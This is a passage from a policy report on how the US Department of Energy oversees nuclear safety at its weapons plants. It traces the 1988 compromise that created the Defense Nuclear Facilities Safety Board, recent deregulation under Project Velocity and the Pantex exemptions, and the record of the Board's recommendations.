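Rocky Flats, the plutonium plant near Denver, had a similar history of postponed safety improvements. The Department built a plutonium building there, Building 371, to reduce workers' radiation exposure and the danger to the public from an earthquake or high winds. It never became fully operational because of design problems, so work continued in the old buildings it was supposed to replace. Peach told Congress in 1987 that repairing Building 371 could cost about $450 million. In the fall of 1988 the Department closed one of the old buildings, Building 771, after an incident exposed three people to radioactive material, according to Time's *Bad Scene at Rocky Flats*.

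On June 6, 1989, agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the Rocky Flats plant to look for evidence of environmental crimes. Rockwell International, which ran the plant, pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten violations of hazardous waste and clean water laws and paid a fine of $18.5 million. Prosecutors did not charge any individuals or the Department of Energy.

The raid came too late to influence the 1988 law that created the Board, but it showed that outsiders with legal powers could enter a secret weapons plant and enforce the law there. The raid is weaker evidence that a regulator would have prevented the harm, because environmental agencies already had authority over the plant's hazardous waste when some of the crimes took place. Their authority also did not cover the nuclear safety of the plutonium work.

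## The case for the Department as its own regulator

According to Offenhauer, Congress and the administration argued in the late 1980s more about how much power to give a safety body for the weapons plants than about whether to create one. Opponents of full regulation, including the Senate Armed Services Committee, feared that a regulator able to stop work would endanger national security.

### The objections of 1987

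Opponents of an outside regulator mainly argued that someone has to weigh the danger of running a plant against the danger of closing it, and that a regulator would be responsible only for the danger of running it. If the NRC shuts a commercial reactor, the utility can buy electricity elsewhere. But warheads need fresh tritium to keep working, and in 1987 the Savannah River reactors were the military's only source of new tritium. The Secretary of Energy was responsible to the President for both safety and the supply of warheads, so opponents wanted the Secretary to decide.

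The Cold War was ending, but nobody knew how much production the country would still need. Offenhauer reports that policymakers were wary of a regulator that could bring about "unilateral disarmament" by imposing delay and expense in the name of safety. Many also thought that ordinary regulation was poorly suited to such complex technical problems.

Keeping regulators out did not prevent the feared loss of production. By the end of 1988 none of the Savannah River reactors was running, although no outside regulator had ordered them to stop, and the country made almost no new tritium for about 15 years. It managed because it was retiring warheads and could reuse their tritium. Nobody could have counted on that in 1987, and a long stoppage might do more harm today.

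Opponents also worried that critics would use the courts to delay the plants, as they had with commercial reactors. If a new law required a regulator to ensure safety at the weapons plants, a judge might read it as forbidding any risk, a standard no plutonium plant could meet. Careful drafting could have avoided much of this problem. The legal standard for commercial reactors is "adequate protection", and a federal appeals court ruled in August 1987 that this does not mean zero risk.

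Another concern was that a regulator might force the Department to spend money repairing an old building that it planned to close, leaving less for a safer replacement. That can be a good reason to put off repairs, but only if the replacement comes into use, which never fully happened at Rocky Flats.

The Department has also long held that safety should be the job of line managers. Its *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2* (2026) defines line management as an "unbroken chain of responsibility" from the Secretary down to the contractors and subcontractors. On this view, a manager who must answer for both output and accidents has more reason to take care than one who can say that a regulator approved the design. But the people higher up the chain have to know enough to question those below them, and the National Academies panel found that the people higher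 up relied heavily on the contractors' judgment.

Congress left regulation with the Department, and the Board does not dispute the Department's legal authority. ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB wants to know how smaller DOE will ensure safety* (2025) reports that the Board's acting chairman, Thomas Summers, wrote in July 2025 that the Department had by statute "the authority to self-regulate" nuclear and worker safety at these plants. Summers was asking how the Department would use that authority with fewer staff.

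### How the Department regulates itself

The Department's safety rules are either federal regulations or directives. The most important regulations for nuclear safety are three parts of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Part 830 covers quality assurance and the safety basis, part 835 limits workers' exposure to radiation, and part 820 sets out how the Department investigates violations and grants exemptions. To change a regulation, the Department normally has to publish a proposal and consider public comments.

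The Department writes its directives internally, and they cover much of the detail, such as fire protection and how to restart a plant. According to the Department of Energy's *Departmental Directives Program* (2024), an office that wants to issue, change or cancel a directive applies to a review board of senior executives from six parts of the Department. These include NNSA and the cleanup office, which run the plants, and the headquarters safety office. The directors of the national laboratories may send an adviser. If the offices cannot agree, the Deputy Secretary decides.

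The detailed technical standards that support the directives go through a similar process. The American Nuclear Society's *EHSS and the DOE's Technical Standards Program* (2026) reports that one speaker called it a "veto process" because a single program manager can block a standard. The Department is trying to change this.

A directive binds a contractor only once it is in the contract. Federal officials first ask the contractor how the new requirements would affect its costs and schedule, then add them to the contract. They can do this without the contractor's consent in the main contracts for running a site, but must negotiate changes to other contracts. If the Department cancels a directive, the contractor must keep following it until someone changes the contract.

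According to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear and Facility Safety Directives*, Part 830 also requires the contractor to have a safety basis, which the Department must approve before the plant can operate. If the contractor later wants to change the work, it uses the "unreviewed safety question" process to check whether the change goes beyond what the Department has approved.

Several groups then watch the plant. The contractor inspects its own work, and federal employees on site, called facility representatives, observe daily operations. The most independent internal inspectors work for the Office of Enterprise Assessments, which does not report to the offices that run the plants. Its enforcement staff investigate possible violations of safety and security rules. In July 2026 they opened a case over a classified computer left unattended and improperly protected at Pantex, and the Department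 of Energy (2026) notified the contractor. The contractor had discovered the incident in November 2025.

The Department can also fine a contractor. The Price-Anderson Act protects contractors from the cost of claims after a nuclear accident, which weakens their financial reason to be careful. In 1988 Congress amended it to allow civil penalties of up to $100,000 per violation per day, a limit that has since risen with inflation. The amendments exempted the universities and nonprofits that ran certain laboratories, including Los Alamos. In 2005 Congress ended the exemption for new contracts, but a nonprofit's penalties in any year still cannot exceed the fees it earns under the contract that year.

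These penalties apply to violations of the regulations. If a contractor ignores a directive, the Department generally has to enforce it through the contract, for example by paying a smaller fee. At weapons sites, the enforcement office can only recommend a penalty under part 820. The head of NNSA, who is also responsible for delivering the warheads, decides whether to issue the notice of violation.

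### The furlough

A federal funding gap early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, showed how much this system depends on federal staff being present. For the first time in recent history, NNSA sent most of its federal employees home, while its contractors continued nuclear work. Each of its seven field offices chose which jobs were essential. Six eventually kept facility representatives on for some duties, but those duties did not always match the amount or type of work under way. DNFSB (2026) told the Secretary that some contractors had done significant work with little day-to-day federal observation.

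Congress and the President caused the funding gap, and the Board's letter reported no accidents from it. But NNSA could have kept more of its overseers at work. The Board kept its own resident inspectors on duty, and it noted that the NRC does the same at commercial plants. If line managers are to be responsible for safety, someone in the federal part of the chain has to be there while the work goes on.

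### The Pantex exemptions

A regulator also has to decide when its own rules should not apply. Under part 820, the Department can exempt a plant from a nuclear safety regulation if special circumstances justify it and the exemption would not create an undue risk. In 2026 NNSA used this power twice at Pantex.

It first exempted the Material Staging Capability, a planned building for holding weapons and nuclear material, from all of part 830's safety-basis requirements. PanTeXas, the company that runs the plant, then requested the same exemption for existing buildings. DNFSB reported that the local field office endorsed the request in the week ending March 13, and a senior NNSA safety official had approved it by March 27, according to DNFSB's *Pantex Plant Activity Report for Week Ending March 27, 2026* (2026). The second exemption covers every existing building in a guarded area that Pantex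 uses for staging and transporting nuclear explosives and material.

There is a reasonable argument for treating these buildings differently, because holding a weapon in place involves fewer steps that can go wrong than taking one apart. NNSA and the contractor described the work there as "non-intrusive". The buildings also seem to be in fair condition. DNFSB reported that one of its inspectors looked at a few of them and found limited cracking in the concrete, no apparent water leaks and no excessive combustible material. But the inspectors had to ask what "non-intrusive" covered, and managers were still working out how to control the hazards.

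The exemption took effect before they had an answer. In April the field office told PanTeXas that the approval "immediately relieves" it of the requirements, including the operating limits and the unreviewed safety question process. According to DNFSB's *Pantex Plant Resident Inspectors Activity Report for Week Ending May 15, 2026* (2026), managers said that most of the old programs would continue until the company had worked out its changes. But the company would no longer declare a violation if workers broke one of the old operating limits in these buildings, or declare a problem if it found a gap in the old safety analysis.

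Other rules still apply, including the Department's explosives standard, which requires PanTeXas to analyze the hazards and put controls in place. The company had relied on its safety basis to meet that requirement, so if it retires the safety basis, it will have to write a separate analysis. The inspectors also asked how the company would judge proposed changes to the work once there was no approved analysis to compare them with.

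Internal oversight worked that spring after a light fixture fell from a tall tower in the same guarded area. The tower was too far from the buildings and transport routes to need inclusion in the old safety analysis, so the exemption had not caused the lapse. PanTeXas closed the issue, but after the field office asked why it had done so, the company reopened it and planned a fact-finding meeting. Federal staff on site can still ask good questions without the safety-basis rules, but they have fewer formal requirements to cite if the company disagrees.

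PanTeXas also asked for relief from a directive that requires a review of earthquake, flood and other natural hazards at least every ten years. The field office endorsed this request too, according to DNFSB's *Pantex Plant Activity Report for Week Ending March 20, 2026* (2026). In July, NNSA found that constructing and operating the planned staging building would have no significant environmental impact, according to the Department of Energy's *Finding of No Significant Impact* (2026).

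The speed of these decisions supports both sides. NNSA's defenders argue that an agency that knows the work can drop a requirement that adds little, without months of hearings. Critics object that the same agency set the rule, wanted the building and granted the exemption. The exemptions are recent, and there is no sign yet that they have caused harm. But NNSA lifted the old controls before it asked for replacements, which is hard to defend because it could have asked for them first.

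### Test reactors without an NRC license

While the Department was loosening rules at its own plants, it was taking on oversight of more private plants. On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear energy. In one of them, he directed the Department to speed up the approval of private test reactors under its own authority, so that developers could build and run them without first getting an NRC license. The Department already authorized research reactors at its laboratories, but the order extended this practice to companies that hoped to sell their designs.

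The Department's Office of Nuclear Energy, which promotes the technology, wrote its own safety directives for this work. The Department of Energy's *Office of Nuclear Energy Occurrence Reporting and Processing of Operations Information* (2025) replaced the Department-wide rules on reporting incidents. A companion order kept inspections by the Office of Enterprise Assessments. But a safety official in the Office of Nuclear Energy, the office under inspection, decides requests for exemptions from that order and has 14 days to do so (Department of Energy, 2025).

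NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* reported that the Department used these directives internally before posting them publicly, and that NPR had filed a request for their release. A Department spokesperson said the directives showed "tremendous strides" in modernizing approvals while maintaining safety and security. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists called their publication "long overdue".

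The Department was more open about changes to regulations. In January 2026 it published a proposal to remove several worker-safety requirements for contractors building and operating reactors under the same office, according to AIHA (2026), an association of workplace health specialists. People could read the proposal and object before it took effect.

The NRC still has a limited role in reviewing the test reactors. Camacho (2026) reported in *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews* that NRC staff may observe the Department's safety reviews, ask questions and submit comments. The NRC can advise the Department on these projects much as the Board does at the weapons plants. The program reunites, for a small group of reactors, the promotion and regulation that Congress separated in 1974.

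### Project Velocity

The Department then turned to the directives for its laboratories and weapons plants. In March 2025, Secretary Chris Wright had given officials 30 days to propose ways to cut red tape, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Acts to Remove Red Tape, Accelerate Mission Execution*. A memo that October set out a broader effort called Project Velocity. By the following spring the Department was reviewing about 80 internal orders, a Los Alamos official told the county council. ExchangeMonitor's *DOE reviewing orders under “Project Velocity” to accelerate nuclear enterprise work* (2026) described the aim as rewriting safety, construction and oversight rules to speed up weapons modernization.

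The Department announced the first results on August 13, 2026. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) said the changes would give scientists, engineers and technicians more time for their main work while keeping "rigorous safety and security standards". It pointed out that Congress, GAO, the National Academies and others had criticized the complexity of the Department's directives for more than three decades. This is the Department's best argument, because several of those critics had also pressed it to improve safety, but it does not settle which rules to drop.

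Counts of the changes differ. Two members of Congress put them at 46 directives revised and four cancelled. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026), which uses the project's new name, counts about 58 directives in what the laboratory calls the first phase, 34 of them in its own contract.

Eight days before the announcement, the Deputy Secretary approved a directive on restarting nuclear plants, probably as part of the project. The directive requires a formal review before a plant restarts after an extended shutdown, defined as 24 months. According to the Department of Energy, the Board had questioned a draft in December 2023 that would have allowed 18 months without a review. A senior official of the contractor can now approve a restart after an extended shutdown or a major modification, based on a review by the contractor's own team.

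The new directive includes safeguards. Reviewers cannot assess work they are directly responsible for, and the Department must agree to the review plan. The Department also keeps the final decision on new plants and on plants it has shut for safety reasons. But the directive keeps the test-reactor program's 14-day limit for deciding exemptions, although a senior nuclear safety official must now agree to each one. According to the Department of Energy, after a review by its own team, a copy of the report must go to the head of the Office of Nuclear Energy, but copies to the headquarters safety office and Enterprise Assessments are optional. These provisions suggest that officials adapted rules meant for experimental reactors to plants that handle plutonium.

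Reporting rules changed as well. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9* shows that two orders were removed from the laboratory's contract on August 18, and it lists no direct replacement. One covered environment, safety and health reporting and the other incident reports, according to a DNFSB list (2026). Fermilab is a physics laboratory, so its contract does not prove that the weapons plants have dropped the same orders. If they have, the Department will find it harder to compare accidents across sites.

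NNSA had already cancelled some of its internal checks. In December 2025 it cancelled the directives that required its chief of defense nuclear safety to review nuclear safety across the agency every two years, according to DNFSB (2026). These reviews had continued for nearly two decades, and NNSA had tied them to a promise to the Board. The loosening began before the Trump administration returned to office, when the Department stopped requiring an industry quality standard for nuclear work in December 2024. The Board warned that safety equipment could become less reliable. However, NNSA accepted most of the Board staff's suggestions when it revised its explosives standard in January 2025. The Board had less chance to influence later changes because the Department withheld many of the drafts, as the Board told Congress (DNFSB 2026).

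In May 2026 NNSA and its contractors also jointly applied for a permanent variance from some of the Department's worker-safety rules. NNSA's *Application for Permanent Variance to Title 10 Code of Federal Regulations* (2026) gave the President's deregulation policy as a reason. A regulator may conclude that a rule is unnecessary, but here NNSA was seeking relief alongside the contractors it oversees.

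"NNSA is a production organization," its head, Brandon Williams, told Salem (2026), in *Williams seeks to shake up NNSA’s ‘business as usual’*. He argued that the United States had "slept for almost 30 years" while Russia, China and North Korea built up their arsenals. If Williams is right about the threat, delays at the plants are harmful, as the opponents of a regulator argued in 1987. But critics expected the Department to give up safety rules under this kind of pressure to produce.

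On November 20, 2026, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that fund the Department, asked its acting inspector general to investigate Project Velocity. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they asked whether contractors had drafted any of the new language, what safety analysis supported the changes, and whether the changes weakened federal oversight. They requested a briefing within 30 days on the scope and timing of the review. If the Department had made these changes through regulations, it would have had to publish its proposals and explain its reasons before the changes took effect.

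## The case for an advisory board: the 1988 compromise

The Department can change a directive without explaining itself to the public, but since 1988 it has had to give its reasons publicly whenever it rejects a formal recommendation from the Board. Congress adopted this requirement as a compromise between members who wanted a strong safety body and members who feared one. Supporters expected that a Secretary of Energy who had to reply in public to respected experts would usually take their advice.

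### The choices in 1987

By May 1987 even the Department accepted that it needed permanent outside review of safety, according to Offenhauer. Congress still had to decide who should appoint the reviewers and what they could make the Department do.

One bill, H.R. 783, would have put the weapons plants under the NRC. Some environmental activists supported the idea, including Robert Alvarez, who joined Senator John Glenn's staff. Most witnesses and the NRC opposed it.

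Representative Norman Dicks of Washington, Hanford's home state, sponsored another bill, H.R. 2047. It would have created an agency, run by a single administrator, with powers close to those of a full outside regulator. The administrator could have set standards for radioactive emissions and would have told Congress every three months whether the Department was meeting them. The administrator could also have suspended operations or construction at any plant where the public's health and safety was "not reasonably protected".

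Glenn's bill, S. 1085, proposed a board of three experts, whom the President would appoint with the Senate's approval. The board would investigate problems, review the Department's safety standards and publish recommendations. Glenn told the Senate Armed Services Committee that these recommendations would be advisory and that the board could not shut a plant.

Under the bill, Glenn's board could not close a plant itself, but its advice could lead to a closure. Peach (1987), in *Key Elements of Effective Independent Oversight of DOE's Nuclear Facilities*, explained that the Department could refuse important safety advice on only three grounds. It could argue that a measure was technically or economically infeasible, but the President then had to certify agreement or order the work done. It could say that it had no money, but the plant then had to close unless the President asked Congress for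 the funds. Or the President could exempt the plant, for up to a year at a time, in the "paramount national security interest".

Secretary John Herrington preferred an advisory committee whose members the Secretary would appoint. While Congress was still debating, the Department created the Advisory Committee on Nuclear Facility Safety, whose chairman later learned of the P-reactor problem from a reporter. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1988) found its charter too weak. The Secretary chose the committee's 12 members, the Department paid for its work, and it had to coordinate with the Secretary before starting any new inquiry. The Secretary could ignore its advice without giving a reason and, because no law had created the committee, could also abolish it.

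### Why the NRC declined

The NRC told Congress that it lacked the resources for the job and that weapons plants differed technically from commercial reactors. It had never dealt with weapons production or the security it required. In testimony that Offenhauer quotes, a spokesman also said that the commission valued "the clear distinction between military and civilian uses of atomic energy".

NRC (1993) later explained in a letter to a House subcommittee why it cared about that distinction. It did not want the public to see a direct link between commercial nuclear power and nuclear weapons. It also did not want an independent agency to become entangled in trade-offs between nuclear safety and national defense.

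Some of these reasons are weaker than others. Congress could have given the NRC more money and staff. The worry about public perception had more to do with the reputation of nuclear power than with the safety of people near weapons plants. But the concern about trade-offs was serious, and opponents of an outside regulator shared it.

The NRC's refusal also meant that Congress would have had to build a regulator from scratch, because no other agency had experience of regulating large nuclear plants from outside. By 1993 the commission no longer objected to regulating some new Department facilities, although it still wanted to stay out of weapons work. NRC (2000) asked Congress to phase in any wider role for the commission, because taking on hundreds of facilities at once would probably overwhelm its staff.

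### How the Armed Services Committee changed Glenn's bill

Glenn chaired the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee, which approved his bill in August 1987. The bill then went to the Armed Services Committee, which had jurisdiction over the weapons program. Five senators sat on both committees, including Glenn and the Armed Services chairman, Sam Nunn.

According to Offenhauer, the Armed Services Committee agreed that a board should make sure production did not overshadow safety. But the committee thought Glenn's bill would let the board demand expensive protection against remote or trivial dangers, and would send minor disputes to the President. Glenn replied that he expected presidential review to be rare and wanted it only for serious disagreements.

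The committee finished an amended version that November. Its main changes, most of which survived in the final act, were:

- **Refusals.** The Secretary could reject a recommendation for any stated reason. The final act has no rule that closes a plant for lack of money.
- **The President.** Only an "imminent or severe" threat would send a recommendation to the President for a decision. The committee gave the example of the Savannah River reactors, which had run at too high a power.
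- **Cost.** The Board would aim for "adequate protection", the standard for commercial plants, and would have to consider whether its proposals were technically and economically feasible.
- **Cleanup.** The Board would concentrate on the safety of production and leave most environmental restoration to environmental regulators, who already had authority over it. The final act did include waste stores such as the Hanford tanks, where a leak could endanger the public.

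The amended text stalled for some months. Congress then put it, with minor changes, into the annual defense authorization act, which President Reagan signed on September 29, 1988. Glenn called the result "a scaled-down version of my proposal". To reassure members who thought this version too weak, Congress required the Board to report after five years on whether to change the Board's powers or replace it with another form of independent oversight.

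### Why advice might be enough

Supporters of the compromise had to explain why the Board would succeed when earlier advisers had often failed to change what the Department did. Joseph Salgado, the Under Secretary of Energy, argued that public scrutiny would make the difference. The Department had been able to ignore earlier committees without consequences, but now the Secretary would have to answer the Board in writing, by a deadline, and usually in public. Congress would see the reasons for a refusal, and if an accident followed, the Secretary could hardly claim not to have known of the danger.

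The Secretary would still make the decision, but the plan also relied on the members' expertise to give their advice weight. A Secretary might dismiss a protest group as hostile to nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to dismiss engineers who had spent their careers on nuclear safety. These engineers could also tell a serious hazard from a trivial one, as the Armed Services Committee wanted.

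Some evidence already suggested that outside advice could work without legal force. The Department had asked the Roddis panel, a group of nuclear experts, to review the N-reactor at Hanford. Peach told senators that the Department's own studies had already identified almost everything the panel recommended. But several months after the panel reported, the Department shut down the reactor ahead of schedule to upgrade its safety systems. The timing suggests that the outside experts helped persuade the Department to take old advice seriously. Even so, the Department did not have to tell Congress or the public which recommendations it was leaving undone, or why, a gap the 1988 act was meant to fill.

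Glenn was less confident about publicity, because much of what the Board and the Department needed to discuss was classified. The theory also depends on a Secretary having something to lose by refusing. That was true in 1987, when Offenhauer found that the Department's allies wanted Congress to pay for rebuilding the weapons plants and thought they needed a credible board to win back the public's trust. A Secretary with firm support from the President and Congress might feel much less pressure.

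### Who sits on the Board and what it can demand

The President appoints the Board's five members, with the Senate's approval, from among civilians who are "respected experts in the field of nuclear safety", according to DNFSB's *Board Enabling Legislation*. No more than three members can belong to the same party. None can work for the Department or its contractors, or have a significant financial relationship with them. Terms last five years, and the act staggered the first ones. Three members make a quorum, although fewer can hold hearings.

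The Board's first duty is to review the Department's safety standards and how the plants apply them. In 1988 those standards were unsettled. The Department had promised that its plants would be at least as safe as comparable commercial ones, but GAO found that it had not decided which commercial rules applied. Du Pont had not compared the Savannah River reactors with commercial criteria in detail since 1967. A 1987 review checked the reactors against 55 criteria drawn from commercial design practice and found that they did not fully meet 16. Without settled standards, it was unclear which of these shortcomings the Department had to fix.

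The Board must also investigate events and practices that could endanger the public, review the design of each new plant before construction begins, and monitor construction, but it cannot delay the project.

The original act let the Board hire up to 100 staff, and Congress had raised the limit to 150 by 2009. The Board can subpoena witnesses and documents, and a federal court can punish anyone who disobeys a court order to comply. It can also require the Secretary to submit reports, including reports that contain classified information.

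The Secretary must cooperate fully with the Board. In 2019 Congress strengthened the Board's right of access from "ready" to "prompt and unfettered", regardless of the hazard category the Department assigns to a plant. A contractor has the same duty only to the extent that its contract requires or it consents. Since the Department writes the contracts, it partly determines how much help the Board gets from the companies that run the plants.

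Congress once gave the Board something close to a veto. In 1991 it barred the Secretary from resuming plutonium work in any building at Rocky Flats until the Board was satisfied with the Department's response to three of its recommendations. The Board remained an adviser everywhere else, but the restriction showed that Congress could make a restart depend on the Board's judgment without turning the Board into a general regulator.

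### How a formal recommendation works

The procedure is in section 2286d of title 42 of the U.S. Code. Congress has amended the section only once, in January 2013, in the same law that described the Secretary as "operator and regulator". The U.S. Code showed no later change as of August 2026, so these deadlines are current:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The Board sends the Secretary a draft | At least 30 days before it sends the final version |
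| The Secretary may comment on the draft | 30 days, or longer if the Board agrees |
| The Board sends and publishes the final recommendation | Prompt publication, then 30 days for public comment |
| The Secretary accepts or rejects it, in whole or in part | 45 days after publication; the Board may allow up to 45 more |
| After a rejection, the Board reaffirms or revises its advice | No deadline |
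| The Secretary makes a final decision on the disputed advice | 30 days after hearing from the Board |
| The Secretary sends a plan for carrying out the accepted parts | 90 days after publishing the final decision; 45 more if the Secretary gives Congress reasons |
| The Secretary completes the plan | One year after sending it, or later with a report to Congress |

The main change in 2013 was the draft stage. Before then, the Board could publish a recommendation as soon as the Secretary had received it. U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023) now requires the Board to include its findings, supporting data and analyses with the draft, so that the Secretary can respond before the text is final. This lets the Department correct mistakes, but it also gives it at least a month to argue for milder wording before the public sees anything.

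The process is slow even when everyone agrees. Suppose the Board made a formal recommendation about the failed sprinklers in the plutonium room, and the Secretary accepted it in full. The draft stage could take 30 days, the reply 45, the plan 90 and the work 365, for a total of 530 days, or more than 17 months, before any extensions or delays in publication. The law does let the Secretary begin the repairs at any time, without waiting for the plan.

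If the Secretary rejects any part of the Board's advice, the Board can repeat the advice or change it. The Secretary then makes a final decision, publishes the reasons and sends them to six committees of Congress. In an ordinary case, the Board cannot then appeal to the President. Congress could still change the law or the Department's budget, but the procedure does not require it to.

Accepting a recommendation does not guarantee that the work will get done. If the Secretary decides that the work is impracticable for budgetary reasons or would affect the ability to meet weapons requirements, the Secretary must report this to the President and the committees. The law sets no penalty for missing a deadline.

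If the Board finds an imminent or severe threat to public health and safety, it skips the draft and sends its recommendation to the Secretary of Energy and the President at the same time, with a copy to the Secretary of Defense for information. The Secretary of Energy gives the President an opinion, and the President decides. The Board must publish the recommendation promptly after the President receives it, and the President must promptly tell Congress the decision and the reasons for it. Surprisingly for an emergency procedure, the law sets no deadline for the President's decision.

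Neither route requires the Board or the Secretary to publish classified information. The Secretary can also restrict the release of some sensitive unclassified information.

### What the Board does not oversee

The law excludes the safety of the nuclear weapons themselves, including their design, from the Board's work. The Board can still examine the building where workers take a warhead apart, and it can obtain any information about the warhead that it needs to do so.

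The Board also does not oversee the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, which is responsible for the reactors in submarines and aircraft carriers. Its remit excludes the transport of nuclear explosives and material, Department sites that do no defense work, and waste repositories that the NRC licenses under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act. The text in force in 2009 also excluded plants belonging to the United States Enrichment Corporation, which enriched uranium.

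The NRC licenses and regulates the excluded repositories, so they have a stronger overseer than the Board. But excluding the weapons and their transport from the Board's oversight did not put them under any other outside regulator.

### GAO's five elements

Peach testified in 1987 that any effective oversight body would need to be independent of the Department, have technical expertise, be able to review plants whenever necessary, have clear authority to make the Department address its findings, and make those findings public. He thought Glenn's original bill met all five requirements.

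GAO had testified under the same title that June, and its summary of that testimony (1987) gives a stronger fourth element: authority to "force DOE to comply with its recommendations". But when GAO listed the June criteria again a year later, it used the milder wording that Peach had used in October. The 1988 act meets the milder criterion because the Secretary has to respond, but it would not meet one that required the Department to comply.

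The finished law compares with the five elements as follows:

| Element | What the law provides | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Presidential appointment and control of its own agenda | The President and Senate fill the seats, and Congress provides the money |
| Technical expertise | Expert members and the Board's own staff | The Board can hire its own experts, but they need the Department's data |
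| Reviews as needed | Inspectors, access rights and subpoenas | The Department and its contractors have to open their doors and files |
| Authority to get a response | Deadlines for a reply and a plan | The Secretary has to answer on time and then do the work |
| Public access | Publication of recommendations and replies | The Department can restrict classified and some other sensitive information |

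The last three elements depend most on the Department. The Board can subpoena documents and witnesses, but a subpoena is a clumsy way to get the daily access an inspector needs. The Board can publish a recommendation, but not information that the Secretary has lawfully restricted. In 2019 Congress also barred it from disclosing other protected information, including material from the Department's internal deliberations. The Board can insist on an implementation plan but cannot make anyone carry it out.

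The Board is independent of the Department but not of the President, who can leave it without a quorum by not filling its seats. The 1988 act gave the President 180 days to make the first five nominations and required regular explanations to Congress if they were late, but it set no such deadline for later vacancies.

Peach had also wanted the law to make the Board specifically responsible for reviewing the plants' safety analyses. The act says only that the Board "may" analyze them, so the Board decides how much staff time to spend on this work. GAO nevertheless recorded its call for independent oversight as implemented. GAO observed in its follow-up note that the law included many of the features it had recommended, but that it was "too soon to tell how effective the board can be".

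## Whether advice changed practice: the Board's recommendations

Between 1990 and 2026 the Board made 63 formal recommendations. Secretaries of Energy accepted 62 of them at least in part, and the Board has closed 60. By those measures, supporters of the 1988 compromise were right to expect that a Secretary who had to answer in public would usually take the Board's advice. But a Secretary can accept a recommendation within weeks, while removing the hazard can take decades. At some plants the hazard shrank mainly because production ended.

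### The tally

The Department of Energy's list of recommendations gives these totals:

| Period | Issued | Still open in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–1994 | 31 | 0 |
| 1995–1999 | 8 | 0 |
| 2000–2004 | 8 | 0 |
| 2005–2009 | 5 | 0 |
| 2010–2014 | 6 | 0 |
| 2015–2019 | 3 | 1 |
| Since 2020 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 63 | 3 |

According to Offenhauer, Energy Secretaries accepted every recommendation in the Board's first two decades and wrote a plan for each. The first rejection came in September 2019, according to *In Troubling Move, DOE for First Time Rejects Safety Board Recommendation* (2019), a statement by the local watchdog group Savannah River Site Watch. The Department's list does not separate full from partial acceptance, so the 62 include both.

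The Board issued almost half of its recommendations in its first five years, when it was examining old plants that no outside body had regularly inspected. It issued none in 2016, 2017 or 2018. Some of the decline probably reflects the end of Cold War production, but the Board also had internal problems. GAO (2025) reports that two outside assessments in 2018 found the Board's members divided and the Board less effective at dealing with Congress and the Department.

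According to the Department's *About Board Recommendations* page, a recommendation closes when the promised actions are complete and the safety issues resolved. By that page's count, 13 of the 49 recommendations made through 2007 were still open (Department of Energy). The Board has sometimes closed a recommendation earlier. In January 2025 it closed Recommendation 2019-1, on hazard controls at Pantex, in a letter that listed five safety issues that were still open. That May it closed a 2012 recommendation on Building 235-F, a disused plutonium building at Savannah River. According to the Department of Energy, work to fill the building with grout will start in fiscal year 2027 and finish in 2030.

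The Department took far longer to carry out some accepted advice than the Board wanted. In 1994 the Board asked it to stabilize thousands of kilograms of unstable plutonium residues, along with hazardous liquids, within three years. The Board issued a second recommendation on the subject in 2000. Fletcher (2014), in *DOE Making Progress on Closing Open DNFSB Recommendations*, reported that the Board approved a plan for the second recommendation in 2006 and closed that recommendation in December 2013, nearly two decades after issuing the first.

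Even a Secretary who agreed with the Board could not always get the work done. Recommendation 93-6 warned that the people who knew how to take old warheads apart safely were retiring without writing down what they knew. The Secretary accepted it in February 1994 and said the Department shared the concern. The Department's first staffing report then left out both figures it had promised, current staffing and how many more people it needed. The Board wrote in its five-year report that the work was still "substantially behind schedule" at the end of the year.

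### Restarting Savannah River and Rocky Flats

The Board's first recommendation, in February 1990, concerned the operators of the Savannah River reactors, whose training had looked poor during the P-reactor restart of 1988. The Board advised the Department to decide what operators needed to know, compare this with the NRC's requirements for commercial plants, and test every operator in writing and in person. The Department sent a plan in July and added to it after the Board found gaps.

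The Department retrained the crews, concentrating on the K-reactor, the only one it eventually decided to restart. Board members, staff and consultants spent more than 300 hours watching them work. By late 1991 Board member John Crawford thought their discipline was approaching that of a naval reactor crew. Another member, Herbert Kouts, recalled that staff had at first asked why anyone was bothering them when they had "run a safe plant all these years".

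The Board also dealt with the emergency cooling problem that had forced cuts in reactor power in the 1980s. Secretary James Watkins authorized a restart on December 13, 1991, at 30% of the reactor's historical full power. Six days later, the Board advised that this level posed no undue risk, but that the evidence on emergency cooling did not support going much higher. Before any increase, it wanted better studies of how the core would cool in an accident.

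The K-reactor last ran in 1992, and only briefly. The Department put it on standby in 1993, shut it down in 1996 and later used the building to store nuclear material, so nobody found out whether the new habits would have lasted under pressure to produce tritium. The Board also does not deserve all the credit for the training, because Watkins, a retired admiral, had been pushing for the same change of culture. But the Board brought specific tests and people who could judge the results, which the Department's local office lacked in 1988.

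The Department disclosed in April 1990 that about 62 pounds of plutonium had collected in the ventilation ducts at Rocky Flats. Enough plutonium in one place can start a chain reaction and give nearby workers a dangerous dose of radiation. A Department official said that, on the most cautious assumptions, a chain reaction would need at least 400 grams. The ducts held about 70 times that amount, though it was spread through several buildings. In June the Board recommended a cleanup before plutonium work resumed. The Department inspected the ducts, built a mock-up for practice, and wrote a separate procedure for each duct.

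The Board also objected when the Department reviewed the readiness of the first building, a chemistry laboratory, before fixing known safety problems. The Department completed a second review, which the Board considered adequate, in January 1992 and then authorized the restart. By then Congress had made restarts at Rocky Flats depend on the Board's judgment, so the Department had a stronger reason to satisfy the Board there than elsewhere. Rocky Flats is therefore weaker evidence that advice alone changed practice.

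### The Hanford waste tanks

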